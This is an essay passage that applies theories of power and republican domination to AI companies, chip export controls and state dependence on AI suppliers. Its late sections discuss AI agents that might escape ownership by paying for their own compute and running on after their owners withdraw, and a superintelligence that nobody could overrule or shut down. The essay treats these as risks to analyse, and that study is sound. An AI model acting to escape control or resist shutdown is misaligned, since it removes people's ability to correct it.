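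A chokepoint may work only once if every use drives customers away. The ministry's figures illustrate when this is likely. Suppose its best substitute is worth 40, and it could build one worth 85 for a one-off cost of 100. The new substitute would reduce its loss in the first year of a cut-off from 70 to 25, saving 45. If the ministry thinks the chance of a cut-off is 1 in 10 each year, it would save an average of 4.5 a year and take about 22 years to recover the cost. If it sees another ministry lose its service and now puts the chance at 1 in 2, the average saving rises to 22.5 a year, and it would recover the cost in less than five years.

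The effect on bystanders matters at least as much as that on the target. Benjamin Thorne, a scholar interviewed in Anderson's *US sanctions* (2026), suggested that the American administration might see the ICC as an "institutional pilot". Other organisations that fear being next have a reason to prepare. Finnish researchers told Demokraatti that the sanctions could become the turning point at which Europe really starts to reduce its technological dependence on the United States.

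However, an alternative can be hard to create even for those who want one. A new payment network is of little use until many banks join, and each bank would rather wait for the others. Farrell and Newman note that China replaced American internet companies with its own only by using state power in ways that would be much harder for small countries and liberal democracies. Chips are hard to replace for a different reason. A customer can switch suppliers without waiting for anyone else, but only if another supplier can make chips that are good enough.

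SWIFT's history is good evidence that a chokepoint can remain effective after being used for coercion. In 2016, four years after it disconnected the Iranian banks, SWIFT carried more than 6.5 billion messages. American pressure on it worked again in 2018, and in 2022 the European Union cut off several large Russian banks. By then Russia had spent years building its own messaging system, but the banks using it were mainly Russian.

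Banks founded SWIFT to avoid depending on Citibank's system, but governments later used SWIFT against some of its members. European governments that now pay for their own AI services could repeat this pattern on a smaller scale if those services run on American chips. They would be safer from being cut off by an American cloud company, but no safer from an American export ban.

The objection is stronger when whoever controls the chokepoint uses it against allies. Farrell and Newman agree with the political scientist Daniel Drezner that American allies are the most likely to bring about real change, if they decide that Washington is abusing its position. Allies rely on these networks more than China or Russia do, and have more of the money, companies and legal authority needed to build replacements.

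American officials sometimes slow this erosion by holding back. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The reported licence for the ICC's software may have a similar explanation. According to Sputnik, a State Department spokesman told the Dutch newspaper that the government often grants such exemptions when they serve American economic and security interests. If the court's computers had stopped working, American software companies would have lost other customers as well as the court.

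A government may also accept the eventual loss of its chokepoint in return for a temporary advantage, such as a five-year delay while a rival develops its own chips. The rival's progress in chipmaking would then not show that the policy had failed, because the government could have expected it from the start. To judge the policy, one would have to compare what the rival built with what it would have built if it had kept buying American chips, and estimate how much it would have invested in its own chips anyway.

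## Can economic and ideological power stand without armies?

Michael Mann thought that economic and military power could not be reduced to each other, although economic power can seem to be an indirect form of military power. For example, a government can cut a data centre off from new chips without sending soldiers, but its order relies on courts and inspectors, who rely on the police. Mann told Maya Adereth in *An interview with Michael Mann* that his involvement in the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament persuaded him to add military power to the three sources of power that the sociologist Max Weber had identified.

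### Four overlapping networks

Mann, in *The Sources of Social Power*, defines power much as Dahl did and finds four sources of it:

- **Ideological power** comes from people's need for meaning, shared norms and ritual. Churches and nationalist movements hold it.
- **Economic power** comes from organising how people extract, make, trade and consume things.
- **Military power** comes from organising concentrated, lethal violence.
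- **Political power** comes from regulating life within a territory from its centre, which is what states do.

Strange's four structures support one another like the faces of a pyramid. Mann's sources of power are networks of people that seldom share the same boundaries. In medieval Europe the Church reached across dozens of kingdoms, merchants' contacts followed the trade routes, and a king's law stopped at his border.

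The American sociologist William Domhoff adopted Mann's model to study who rules the United States. In *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, he explains that none of the four kinds of power is always the most basic, although one or two usually dominate at a given time. People can also turn one kind into another, as when a company's owners use their money to influence a government.

### Merchants under weak kings

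Medieval Europe is a good test of whether trade and belief can thrive without armies. After the western Roman Empire collapsed, its territory broke up into many small, weak states. Mann estimates that even in 1505, the English state's activities involved less than 1 per cent of national wealth. Yet between 1150 and 1250 trade flourished, and merchants and craftsmen ran their own institutions with an independence that Mann found in no other civilisation. The Church helped by spreading common norms, which made it safer for strangers to deal with one another.

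However, economic power still had armed force behind it. Feudal lords used their own soldiers to control the peasants who worked their land. In a series of battles between 1302 and 1315, infantry with spears defeated nobles on horseback, and later heavy guns could destroy castles. Lords now needed a state that could pay for a standing army. Merchants trading over longer distances wanted protection from bandits and petty rulers, so they lent kings the money to raise troops.

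Economic and ideological power therefore lasted for centuries without a strong state, but still depended on someone's soldiers. When weapons changed, property owners had to rely on different soldiers.

Businesses also need states for reasons that have little to do with violence. In *An Invitation to a Four-Network Theory of Power* (2012), Domhoff points out that the United States tried to manage without a central bank for much of the nineteenth century. The country's bankers had plenty of economic power but couldn't regulate themselves, and after the financial panic of 1907 the most powerful of them concluded that they had to work together to create a central bank. The Federal Reserve opened a few years later.

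### How power reaches people

Mann also sorts power by how it works, using three pairs of terms:

- **Collective and distributive power:** People gain collective power by cooperating, while distributive power is what some people hold over others. Workers and managers can build cars together that none of them could build alone, but they disagree about how to divide the proceeds.
- **Authoritative and diffused power:** Authoritative power works through commands that people knowingly obey, as soldiers do. Diffused power spreads without commands. When the price of bread rises, families buy less of it, though nobody has told them to.
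- **Extensive and intensive power:** Extensive power organises many people over a wide area, and intensive power obtains a strong commitment from those it reaches. A currency can be used across a continent by people who care nothing for it, while a small sect may persuade its members to give up their homes.

Mann thinks power is most effective when it combines both halves of each pair. By that standard, a leading AI company's power over the public is rather lopsided. A popular chatbot reaches a great many people, but few of them would make sacrifices for the company that owns it.

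Much of AI's influence on working life is diffused. A law firm may adopt AI because its rivals have used it to cut their fees, even if the firm's partners dislike the technology and no supplier has approached them.

### Why people comply when they would rather not

Lukes thought people might accept their position because someone had shaped their beliefs. Mann offered a simpler explanation, which he called organisational outflanking. People at the bottom comply because they have no organisation of their own through which to resist, and they live and work inside organisations that others control.

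*Outflankers Or Outflanked?* (Alraies, 2024) reviews later work on the idea, much of which builds on the sociologist Stewart Clegg. Clegg argued that people may not know the rules of the game, may not know that others share their complaint, or may know this but be kept apart, for example by a ban on discussing pay. People who know all of this may still decide that resisting would do them more harm than good.

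Suppose 200 hospitals each pay an AI company £1 million a year. Together they could run an open-weight model for a fixed £60 million a year, or £300,000 each. A hospital that tried this alone would have to pay the full £60 million, and the joint scheme saves money only if more than 60 hospitals join. If their contracts forbid them to discuss prices, they may never learn that the others are interested, and each will keep paying the company even though all of them would prefer the joint scheme.

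A campaign to change the hospitals' beliefs would achieve little, because those beliefs don't cause their dependence. A health ministry that brought the hospitals together might end their dependence within a year or two. If they still stayed with the supplier, that would be some evidence for Lukes's explanation, or just evidence that the supplier's model is good. The Appalachian valley that Gaventa studied may have had both kinds of compliance.

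A leading state can outflank other governments in much the same way by negotiating chip supplies with each separately. Ten middle-sized countries that bargained as a group would be a more important customer than any one of them, but they would first have to agree on what to ask for.

### Power that grows in the gaps

Outflanking helps explain why arrangements last. To explain how they change, Mann used "interstitial emergence", in which new power grows in gaps that existing institutions do not control. His main example, in the first volume of *The Sources of Social Power* (Mann, 1986), is the rise of the bourgeoisie. Merchants in medieval towns made deals with landowners, tenant farmers and rich peasants, and treated land and labour as things to buy and sell. They did not set out to capture the feudal system, but their deals formed new networks that eventually mattered more than the feudal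 ones.

AI can enter a hospital in a similar way. A few doctors start using a chatbot to draft letters before the hospital has a policy on it, then others use it to summarise patients' histories. By the time the managers discuss the chatbot, half the staff depend on it, although nobody has defeated the managers in an argument and no committee has kept the question off their agenda.

Leading companies and states should also expect challenges from interstitial emergence, which Mann thought no society had ever been organised tightly enough to prevent. A company may watch its largest rivals closely and still lose customers to small firms that adapt open-weight models for uses it never considered.

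### What rulers may do, and how far they can reach

Mann's best-known idea, from *The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984), is a distinction between two kinds of state power. Despotic power is what a ruling elite can do without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions there. Mann used this distinction to explain why people complain that the modern state is too powerful even though its leaders cannot have a critic executed on a whim, as many kings could.

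The Red Queen in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, as Mann calls her, can shout "off with his head" and have it done, provided the victim is nearby. Once he is out of sight, she has trouble finding him. A modern democracy can't behead him, but it knows his address and takes tax from his wages before he receives them. The two kinds of power vary independently, which gives four types of state:

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
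|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic: modern capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: ancient Egypt, Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

These are simplified types, and Mann expected real states only to approximate them. He chose the word "bureaucratic" because a bureaucracy is good at carrying out decisions but does not set its own goals.

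Over the centuries, infrastructural power has grown enormously, while despotic power has risen and fallen with no clear trend. Ancient emperors claimed to own everything, but in practice they governed through local notables because their armies could not march far without fresh supplies. In the Near East before Alexander the Great, the limit was about 60 to 75 miles. Despotic power can even reduce a state's reach. Mann thought Britain mobilised its people more fully in the Second World War than Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union because its people had more say.

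AI seems likely to increase infrastructural power first. A tax office that can check only one return in fifty might use a model to check all of them. This need not make the government more despotic towards large companies or well-organised voters. But Mann warned that a state with more infrastructural power makes more binding rules, and so becomes more likely to act despotically towards individuals and weak minorities. A person wrongly refused a benefit because of a model's error may find it hard to negotiate even with a democratic state.

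### Who gets to use the techniques

Mann listed four techniques that extended the reach of states: a division of labour, writing, coinage with standard weights and measures, and faster transport and communication. None of them belongs only to states. In Mesopotamia, scribes at temple storehouses used early writing to record who owned what and who owed what to the community. Writing then became an important tool of the first empires and strengthened their despots. By about 1000 BC, though, traders, village priests and small trading peoples such as the Phoenicians had taken the lead with simpler alphabets, which strengthened them as rivals to the despots.

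States also adopt techniques from private groups. The Soviet Union's systems of surveillance and accounting resembled those that Western companies had pioneered. Mann concluded that almost no technique of power necessarily belongs to the state or to private groups.

Under this pattern, AI would spread from the companies that developed it to states, and from leading companies and states to everyone else. The first movement is well under way, and open-weight models are contributing to the second.

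But a Phoenician trader needed only some training and something to write on, whereas a frontier model needs a huge number of chips. Mann also describes a technique that spread less evenly. From the thirteenth century, armies that combined infantry, cavalry and artillery became so expensive that only centralised states could supply them, and duchies, prince-bishops and leagues of towns lost power as a result. The most capable models may likewise stay with a few organisations, while older and smaller ones spread widely, as writing did. If so, ordinary organisations will keep gaining abilities without catching up with the leaders.

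### A leading company and a leading state

Google's parent, Alphabet, is a useful case because it is both a cloud company and an AI developer. Its economic power is both authoritative and diffused, since it gives orders to its employees and affects millions of other businesses through its prices. It also has some ideological power, because people use its search engine, YouTube and its chatbot to learn about the world. But this power is extensive rather than intensive, since people can use these services without adopting Alphabet's values.

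Alphabet has little political power in Mann's sense. It makes rules for app developers and advertisers in many countries, but it governs a set of services, not a territory. Mann said the same of General Motors, which "does not rule the territory around Detroit". Alphabet also has no army. It can sell technology to armed forces or refuse to, but it cannot order them to protect a data centre.

The United States is strong on all four sources of power, though less so than a list of its resources might suggest. Mann told Adereth that it had not won a significant war since 1945. It destroyed Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq but could not impose a client government afterwards. Its economic power over AI comes mostly from taxing, licensing and buying from companies it does not own, and Domhoff would add that the owners of large companies have considerable power over the government. According to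 Ralph Schroeder's *Introduction* to *Global Powers* (2016), Mann considered ideology and the military the two main forces behind American power abroad.

At home the United States is a bureaucratic state, with great reach but little freedom to ignore organised interests. It has more freedom abroad. Mann observed that state elites can still make foreign policy much as they like, while domestic groups constrain them on other matters. For example, the rule on Chinese companies' access to chips in foreign data centres took effect two months before the deadline for requesting changes. Mann defined despotic power as power over a state's own society, so applying the term to foreign companies stretches it, though the lack of negotiation is similar.

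China differs most in how its sources of power are connected. Mann wrote that in an authoritarian state, all significant power has to pass through the state's chain of command. Party policy already governs DeepSeek's answers, so the state shares directly in any ideological power the company gains. But state control does not provide the advanced chips that China cannot buy.

Alphabet can hold great economic power without soldiers, much as medieval merchants did, because states with armies protect it. The American state has soldiers but relies on companies for its lead in AI.

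### When the state runs on a company's systems

Mann assumed that a modern state reaches into society through its own infrastructure. If a pensions ministry uses a company's model to assess claims, detect fraud and answer letters, the ministry's reach grows, but the company owns part of the infrastructure it depends on.

The closest parallel in Mann's essay is the feudal state, which governed through infrastructure that nobles, clergy and towns controlled and provided by contract. A king who wanted troops had to ask the lords who commanded them. A ministry that wants to change how it assesses pensions may likewise have to ask its AI supplier, and perhaps wait for the next version of the model.

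The parallel is limited because feudal nobles had soldiers and could resist a king's orders, whereas a modern government can take its supplier to court, regulate it or even nationalise it. These remedies are much weaker against a foreign supplier, whose home government can also give it orders and so gain power within the customer country's administration. The International Criminal Court's prosecutor, for example, lost his email account because of American sanctions.

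One can tell whose power it is by asking what would happen if the supplier refused an instruction. If the ministry could compel the supplier, or move the work elsewhere before the next pension payments were due, the power would still be largely the state's. If the ministry had to bargain, it would have less infrastructural power than its efficient service suggests. The ministry would be in a better position if it ran the model on its own computers, with staff who understood it, than if it could use the model only over the internet.

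Governments usually get into this position by choice. Mann rejected the idea that markets had simply overpowered states in the 1980s and 1990s. States themselves had deregulated finance, and he thought they did so mainly to suit powerful people at home. A ministry may likewise choose to buy AI because it is cheaper this year, but it cannot easily reverse the decision later. Mann described how ancient rulers gave land and offices to their agents, who gradually came to treat them as private property. A ministry could lose control in a similar way if the supplier's engineers became the only people who knew how the pension system worked.

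Private suppliers can also restrain a government. When Microsoft disabled services that an Israeli intelligence unit had used for mass surveillance, it made the unit negotiate with someone outside the state, which limits despotic power as Mann defined it. This limit is not very dependable, because the public has no say in which uses a company objects to.

### Can military and political power be separated?

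In his *Introduction* to *An Anatomy of Power* (2006), Schroeder considers Mann's separation of military from political power contentious. Weber defined the state partly by its monopoly on violence. If a state controls both the army and the law, military and political power may be two names for the power of one organisation.

Mann accepted that military and political power overlap in modern states. But guerrillas fight without a state, and officers sometimes overthrow the government they serve. Domhoff adds that the first states had little or no military capability. Mann also argued that armies and governments have different ranges. An army can punish disobedience far from home, but it can control everyday life only near its own troops and supply lines. Britain defeated Argentina in the Falklands in 1982 and could have done so again, but Mann thought it quite incapable of giving the islands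 a political future.

If the critics are right, the American government's chip licences and its armed forces are parts of the same power, and every company that obeys a licence is indirectly yielding to force. A state with a weak army could then never lead in AI, however good its regulators were.

Mann's separation of political and military power allows for more possibilities. The European Union, which has no army of its own, can have political power over AI companies that want to sell there. An army can also come to depend on a company's model while the politicians who command the army do not. The separation seems more useful for AI because a single category would hide disagreements between ministers, generals and suppliers. It doesn't settle whether force ultimately decides those disagreements.

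### Does Mann undervalue ideas?

Schroeder reports that critics have attacked Mann's treatment of ideology most strongly. Joseph Bryant thought Mann had neglected ideology in the case of early Christianity, and Philip Gorski thought he had neglected it in the rise of the modern state. David Priestland made a similar complaint about the 2008 financial crisis, when experts and financiers advocated quite different responses. Mann conceded to Adereth that his treatment had been "fairly weak at first".

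Schroeder defends Mann by arguing that an idea has no effect unless some organisation or network carries it. Mann thought the French Revolution's ideas had a limited effect abroad because they lacked this kind of support and because France lost its wars.

Applying Mann's approach to AI would mean measuring a company's ideological power by whom its chatbot reaches, how often, and what else those people hear. The eight-week trial of covert persuasion supports this cautious approach.

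The critics would pay more attention to ideas that no single company spreads, such as the belief that AI is inevitable or that machines judge better than people. A minister who believes this may replace a working system before any supplier has asked for the contract. If such beliefs are important, AI leaders have more power than one would estimate from their customer numbers, and that power would survive the collapse of any one company. But the public may not defer to AI. Mann told Adereth that during the Covid-19 pandemic he was surprised by how little faith people in many countries had in science, and how much more they trusted those around them.

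### Is AI itself a holder of power?

Schroeder also thinks Mann should have counted science and technology as a separate source of power. Mann replied that science greatly increases what people can do together but has "very little distributive power", because scientists place it at the service of others. Physicists made nuclear weapons possible, but governments and armies decided what to do with them.

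AI researchers are harder to describe as servants, since some of them run the companies that sell their inventions. But their power to set prices comes from owning a business, so it is economic power. Mann's position would be hard to defend if researchers could make governments comply through their knowledge alone.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) goes further than Schroeder, arguing that certain advanced AI systems are no longer just tools but a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. Power flows among the four in five forms: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. The list resembles Mann's, with epistemic and narrative power covering much of what he called ideology. But Mann's sources of power are means that people use through organisations, whereas here an AI system can hold power itself.

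This does not require AI to be conscious or count as a person. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point out that we already treat companies as actors because of their position and effects, and that AI systems now screen job applicants, decide on loans and make financial trades with little human involvement. They think laws written for products or online platforms do not address the combined effect of such systems. They propose checks and balances among the four actors, modelled on the constitutional separation of powers.

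Employers who all buy similar screening software could shut out an applicant without anyone planning it, just as banks with the same credit model could shut out a borrower. Mann's idea of diffused power already covers this case. Markets have always constrained people without anyone giving an order, and this can be explained without treating the market as an actor. The same is true of the software, and calling it an actor could make it easier for the employers and the supplier to avoid blame.

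A fourth actor would be more useful for describing AI systems that had escaped this kind of ownership. Such systems could arise through interstitial emergence. If AI agents traded with one another, paid for their own compute and kept running after their owners withdrew, they would have formed a network that no existing institution controlled. A system that screens job applicants has not escaped ownership, because the employer can cancel its subscription.

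## When does structural power become domination?

An AI company can have structural power over a hospital without dominating it, just as a water company can have power over a town that it must serve on published terms. Republicans, political philosophers who take their name from the Roman republic, have given the most detailed account of the difference. The Romans thought a slave was unfree even if his owner, or *dominus*, let him do as he liked, because he still needed the owner's permission. Modern republicans apply the same reasoning to husbands, employers and governments, and recently to companies that supply AI.

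### The power to interfere at will

The philosopher Philip Pettit is the best-known modern republican. In *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026), he starts with a person choosing between several options. Someone else interferes by removing an option, replacing it with another (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. Anyone who can do this at will dominates the chooser, even if he never does it. Pettit gives the example of an employee whose boss could fire her for speaking out about the government but lets her say what she likes at election time. The boss still dominates her, because she can speak freely only with the boss's permission.

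The supplier of a hospital's treatment software can interfere in all these ways. It can delete a drug from the ranked list, charge extra for a feature the doctors rely on, or describe a drug as riskier than it is.

Republicans often call such power "arbitrary". They mean that nothing checks it, so even a wise decision can be arbitrary in this sense.

Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it affects people's basic liberties, the choices they need to live well in their society, such as whom to associate with, where to live and what contracts to sign. Under his "eyeball test", people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He also assumes that dominating a group matters only because of what it does to the individuals in it, so in the hospital's case the complaint belongs to the patients and staff.

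According to Pettit, a dominator must know about its power, but the person it dominates need not. This is stricter than Lukes's test, which attributes power to companies that could have found out what they were doing. If a supplier's engineers did not know that their software could steer prescriptions towards one drug, Pettit would say only that the supplier might come to dominate the doctors. Oddly, the supplier could then become a dominator just by learning from a private audit what its software can do.

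### Why a kind owner still dominates

Suppose the supplier's owner is kind and has never treated a customer unfairly. The owner might still turn against the hospital one day, and the hospital should worry about this in proportion to how likely it is. Pettit thinks the hospital also has reason to object to being in the owner's power now, however unlikely the owner is to use that power. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit 2024) describes freedom as not being subject to another's will, "even a benevolent other".

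Dependence on someone's kindness also affects how people behave. The hospital's director has a reason to praise the software in public and keep her criticisms to herself, though the owner has never asked her to.

Pettit and the political theorist Frank Lovett therefore deny that powerful people can end domination by restraining themselves. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains, Lovett has argued that self-restraint does not even reduce it. Pettit makes an exception for an inner block that leaves a person unable to use their power, as a deep-seated neurosis might. Ordinary good character doesn't qualify, because an owner who chooses to be kind remains able to stop.

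The political scientist Ian Shapiro thinks Pettit's account of domination misses something. He imagines a playground bully who could beat up any smaller child but is known to attack only Black children. On Pettit's account, the bully seems to dominate all the smaller children equally, even though the Black children have more to fear. Republican theorists can reply that domination is not the only evil, and that the Black children also face a greater risk of violence. Likewise, an AI company's good character may reduce the harm its customers should expect, even if it leaves them just as dependent.

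The philosopher Marilyn Friedman would count only actual or attempted interference as domination. Victoria Costa points out that, by this definition, a husband does not dominate a wife who avoids his anger by constantly flattering him. The hospital director's tact would likewise count as evidence that nothing was wrong.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the real evil is subordination, which means ranking as another person's inferior. In his account, subordination requires the stronger party to use or welcome the power, or the weaker party to submit to it, for instance by feeling afraid or grateful. Either party may therefore be able to end it by changing their attitude. Pettit contrasts this with domination using Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If Torvald meant well and regretted his power, that could end Nora's subordination,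 but he would still dominate her until the law or custom changed.

Kolodny also holds that people can rank only below other people, so a company cannot subordinate anyone, although its owner can. But patients who have never heard of the supplier cannot be the owner's subordinates, because they are unaware of his power. Pettit's concept therefore seems more useful for AI suppliers, which can affect many people who don't know the suppliers exist.

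### Rules, exits and control

In Lovett's 2010 version of the theory, A dominates B if B depends on a relationship with A that would be hard to leave, A has more power than B within it, and no effective, publicly known rules constrain how A uses that power. Lovett has since dropped the requirement that A have more power than B, because the philosopher Andreas Schmidt persuaded him that two equally matched gunslingers could dominate each other.

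The first condition explains why competition helps prevent domination. If a worker can easily get an equally good job elsewhere, her employer has little hold over her. Likewise, an AI supplier has little hold over a hospital that can replace it cheaply, because the better the hospital's alternatives are, the less it would concede to keep the service.

Lovett defends the condition about rules with a story. A powerful group runs a society for its own benefit, and the other groups, too weak to challenge it, ask only that it write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. The powerful group agrees, since the rules will still favour it. Members of the weaker groups now "know exactly where they stand" (Lovett, quoted in Sparks and Jayaram, *Rule by Automation*, 2022), so they can plan their lives and no longer need to curry favour. Lovett counts this as a reduction in domination.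 He accepted the uncomfortable implication that even apartheid might have ceased to be domination if officials had followed strict and explicit rules, though it would still have been oppressive.

Pettit asks for more than Lovett does, because he thinks the people subject to a power must share control over it. Suppose the supplier's lobbyists draft a law that lets it double its prices every January but forbids any other change to its terms. The hospital can now plan ahead and has less reason to flatter anyone, so Lovett would see an improvement. Pettit would object that the supplier still controls the rules and that the hospital's patients and staff have no share in that control.

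Pettit's condition is hard to meet even in a democracy, where each voter has almost no control. He responds with the "tough-luck test". If the state builds a prison near your home, you may be furious, but you should have good reason to think that the decision would have been the same without any ill will towards you. Elections, courts and protest are supposed to make this true. The standard is reasonable, but checking whether a state meets it is much harder than checking whether a rule exists and a judge enforces it.

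### Can a market dominate anyone?

Pettit and Lovett agree that only agents, meaning people or organised groups such as companies and states, can dominate. Lovett imagined an island whose slave owners repent and sail away. The people they had enslaved may go hungry, but in his view nobody dominates them any longer.

The political theorist Alex Gourevitch challenges this view by drawing on nineteenth-century American labour reformers. They complained that a privileged few owned the land and tools, so a worker could not produce anything without working for a boss. No employer has power over a worker who hasn't found a job yet, but she will soon have to take a job or go without an income. Gourevitch argues that the way society distributes property already limits her freedom.

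William Clare Roberts finds a similar idea in Marx. Even when they think something else would be better, producers have to make what is most profitable or lose their place in the market to those who do. They can offer better or cheaper goods, but this only reinforces the market and gives them no way to challenge it.

Dorothea Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan are more concerned with people's standing before laws and customs. Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, asks whether someone who points a gun at you in a park dominates you. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her answer depends on the society around them. If the mugger has just escaped from slavery and his victim is an elderly slave owner, the mugger has the upper hand for a few minutes, but the law still treats him as property, so it would be strange to say he dominates his victim. Gädeke accepts that individuals can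 dominate others when laws and customs back them, but thinks the laws and customs can also dominate. Hasan, in *Republicanism and Structural Domination*, argues that the institution of slavery dominates the slave and labour law dominates the worker, and denies that individuals as such ever dominate anyone.

Republican theorists usually reply that structures enable agents to dominate but do not dominate anyone themselves. In some warehouses, for example, an algorithm sets workers' tasks and cuts their hours if they are slow, and they typically have no way to contest its decisions. A follower of Pettit would hold the company responsible, because it installed the algorithm and could remove it. Hasan objects that this kind of reply leaves no essential difference between a tyrant and a bandit, since both simply have the means to interfere.

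Pettit adds that people can have a just complaint even when nobody has wronged them. If a new technology makes their skills worthless, they can complain to the state, which can remedy the problem, without accusing anyone of causing it. This seems to meet much of the critics' concern, but it doesn't fully answer Gourevitch, because the worker without a job seems unfree before any employer has power over her.

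Bryan notes in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market* that supporters of Gourevitch's idea have left unclear what it means to have "no reasonable alternative". A ministry could usually manage without AI by hiring more clerks and accepting longer delays. Whether the AI market dominates the ministry depends on whether that alternative is reasonable, and reasonable people will disagree about that.

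In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, Abizadeh (2025) argues that agents can hold structural power that does not work through their intentional actions, a view that could narrow the gap. Brian Barry had objected that getting the outcome you want without intervening is no evidence of power. His objection is useful here because a supplier that only profits from its customers' habits may be lucky, while one that could also change its customers' terms at will has power over them.

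### Does nearly everyone dominate someone?

If the capacity to interfere is enough for domination, nearly everyone dominates someone. A strong man could overpower his neighbours, and a persuasive one could talk gullible people out of their savings. Christopher McCammon calls this the problem of "cheap domination". He imagines a neighbour who owns the only swimming pool for a hundred miles. No rule limits whom she may turn away, and you stay on good terms with her because you would be sorry to lose the use of the pool. McCammon argues that this meets Lovett's conditions for domination, but hardly anyone would call it an injustice.

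Groups make the problem worse, because a few people could always band together against any one person. Simpson (2017) turned this into an objection to Pettit's whole theory. If the people have enough power to resist the government, they also have enough to dominate any individual, so everyone is dominated by either the government or the people.

Pettit replies that a group that might form is different from one that already has power over you. When citizens check their government, they follow ready-made plans such as elections. Drivers work together to avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but those rules give them no plan for attacking cyclists. A group can still dominate someone without holding a meeting. If you walk into a café full of hostile racists, and each knows that the others would back him if he told you to get out, they dominate you.

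Five AI companies that could conceivably agree to blacklist a hospital they supply do not yet dominate it. They would dominate it if each knew that the others would also refuse any customer that one of them refused.

McCammon's solution is a stricter definition, under which A dominates B only if A can make refusing worse for B than cooperating across a very wide range of possible demands, and if A alone decides how to use this power. If the pool is worth £100 a year to you, its owner can get at most £100 worth of favours from you. But a supplier whose withdrawal would close a hospital's scanning department could demand the hospital's patient records, a large payment and its public support.

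Gädeke's distinction also avoids this problem. The strong man has only an opportunity to hurt people, since the law would protect them and punish him. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most theories of this type also imply that a gangster who collects protection money does not dominate his victims, because society does not recognise his authority. That implication may be wrong, since a shopkeeper who pays him every week might consider herself dominated.

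The political theorist Orlando Lazar accepts that some domination is trivial. *Micro-domination* (Lazar, 2021) describes well-paid bankers who copy their boss's clothes and laugh at his jokes to win a bonus they don't need. Lazar thinks the boss may well dominate them, but that we needn't care very much. He also distrusts intuitions about which relationships are harmless, because earlier republicans complained about being treated like slaves or women while seeing little wrong with how men treated actual slaves and women.

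His main reason is that trivial powers can add up. A psychiatric patient may need a nurse's permission to use the phone or see a friend. No single decision does serious harm, but together they can control the patient's life. An official who reviewed the nurse's powers one at a time might approve them all.

AI suppliers make many small decisions that affect their customers. Suppose a supplier makes 200 minor changes a year to a hospital's system. Each change takes up three hours of staff time, and appealing against it would take ten. No single appeal is worth making, yet the hospital loses 600 hours a year. Lazar compares appeals to fire alarms, which work only if someone sets them off, and contrasts them with inspections, which don't require a complaint. Inspections cost more and cover many cases where nothing is wrong, but they can catch problems the hospital has learned to tolerate. This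 is a good reason to examine an AI supplier's whole relationship with its customers before deciding that its powers are harmless.

### From social media to superintelligence

Several scholars have applied the republican theory to AI. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, uses it to criticise the companies behind social media and online advertising. He describes a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that advertisements won't give away the surprise. Nobody has interfered with the man, but he has changed his behaviour to suit an advertising system he can't control. This looks like domination, though Hamilton admits that the stakes are low.

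Hamilton's political examples are more serious. When a man built a chatbot on ChatGPT to run for mayor, OpenAI shut off his access. This may have been sensible, but a company had made a decision about an election that voters could not review. Hamilton doubts that users can escape by closing their accounts, because avoiding companies such as Google would mean giving up much of the internet, and other people's feeds would still influence who governs them. He welcomes settings that give users more control, but thinks only international institutions can hold such companies to account across borders.

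In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas (2025) makes the broader claim that AI dominates every citizen of a digital society, including through systems that seem innocent. Maas reasons that everyone has basic liberties, and that these increasingly depend on AI systems that nobody can hold to account, because regulation is ineffective. A bank's model that decides who can get a mortgage, for instance, affects people's freedom to choose where to live, one of Pettit's basic liberties. But the conclusion about every citizen depends on regulation being equally ineffective everywhere, and someone who can challenge the bank's decision before an ombudsman is in a better position than someone who can't.

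Maas describes domination as a relation between the person and the AI. Sparks and Jayaram deny that this is possible on Pettit's view, because automated systems have no will. They also argue that automation could reduce domination by the state. A police officer with wide discretion to search people can act on his mood, whereas a machine that applies a fixed rule gives the same result however politely people treat it. They accept that a bank's system may simply carry out the bankers' wishes, so they want elected representatives to control such systems and citizens to be able to appeal.

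Their claim that AI has no will was more convincing in 2022 than it is now. Pettit now describes an agent as a system that can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its picture of those circumstances. He does not discuss AI, but the AI agents that now carry out long software tasks seem to fit this description. Even so, an AI agent would dominate people only if it had unchecked power over them and knew that it did. If a bank can overrule its software, the bank is still the dominator.

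Many researchers hope to avoid disaster by making a superintelligent AI care about people. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that computers might decide to keep us as pets if we were lucky, and answers that "the pets of kind owners are still pets". He argues that an AI nobody could overrule would be our master even if it cared about us.

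Sparrow anticipates the reply that such an AI would act only in our interests, or would consult us first. He argues that a benevolent dictator can do both, and that citizens are free only if they can resist when the ruler stops listening. He thinks that even a guarantee from its designers that the AI would never want to harm us would not be enough, because it could still harm us if it wanted to. It would have to be incapable of wanting to, rather like the person with Pettit's disabling neurosis. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such a limit, and fears that it might make a mistaken idea of our interests permanent. He concludes that concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

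The argument works if a superintelligent AI could defeat every attempt to restrain it, an assumption Sparrow takes from the writers he criticises. If people could reliably shut the AI down, it would be more like a powerful official they could dismiss. It would then matter who had the power to shut it down, because a company or state that held this power alone could dominate everyone else.

### Three suppliers

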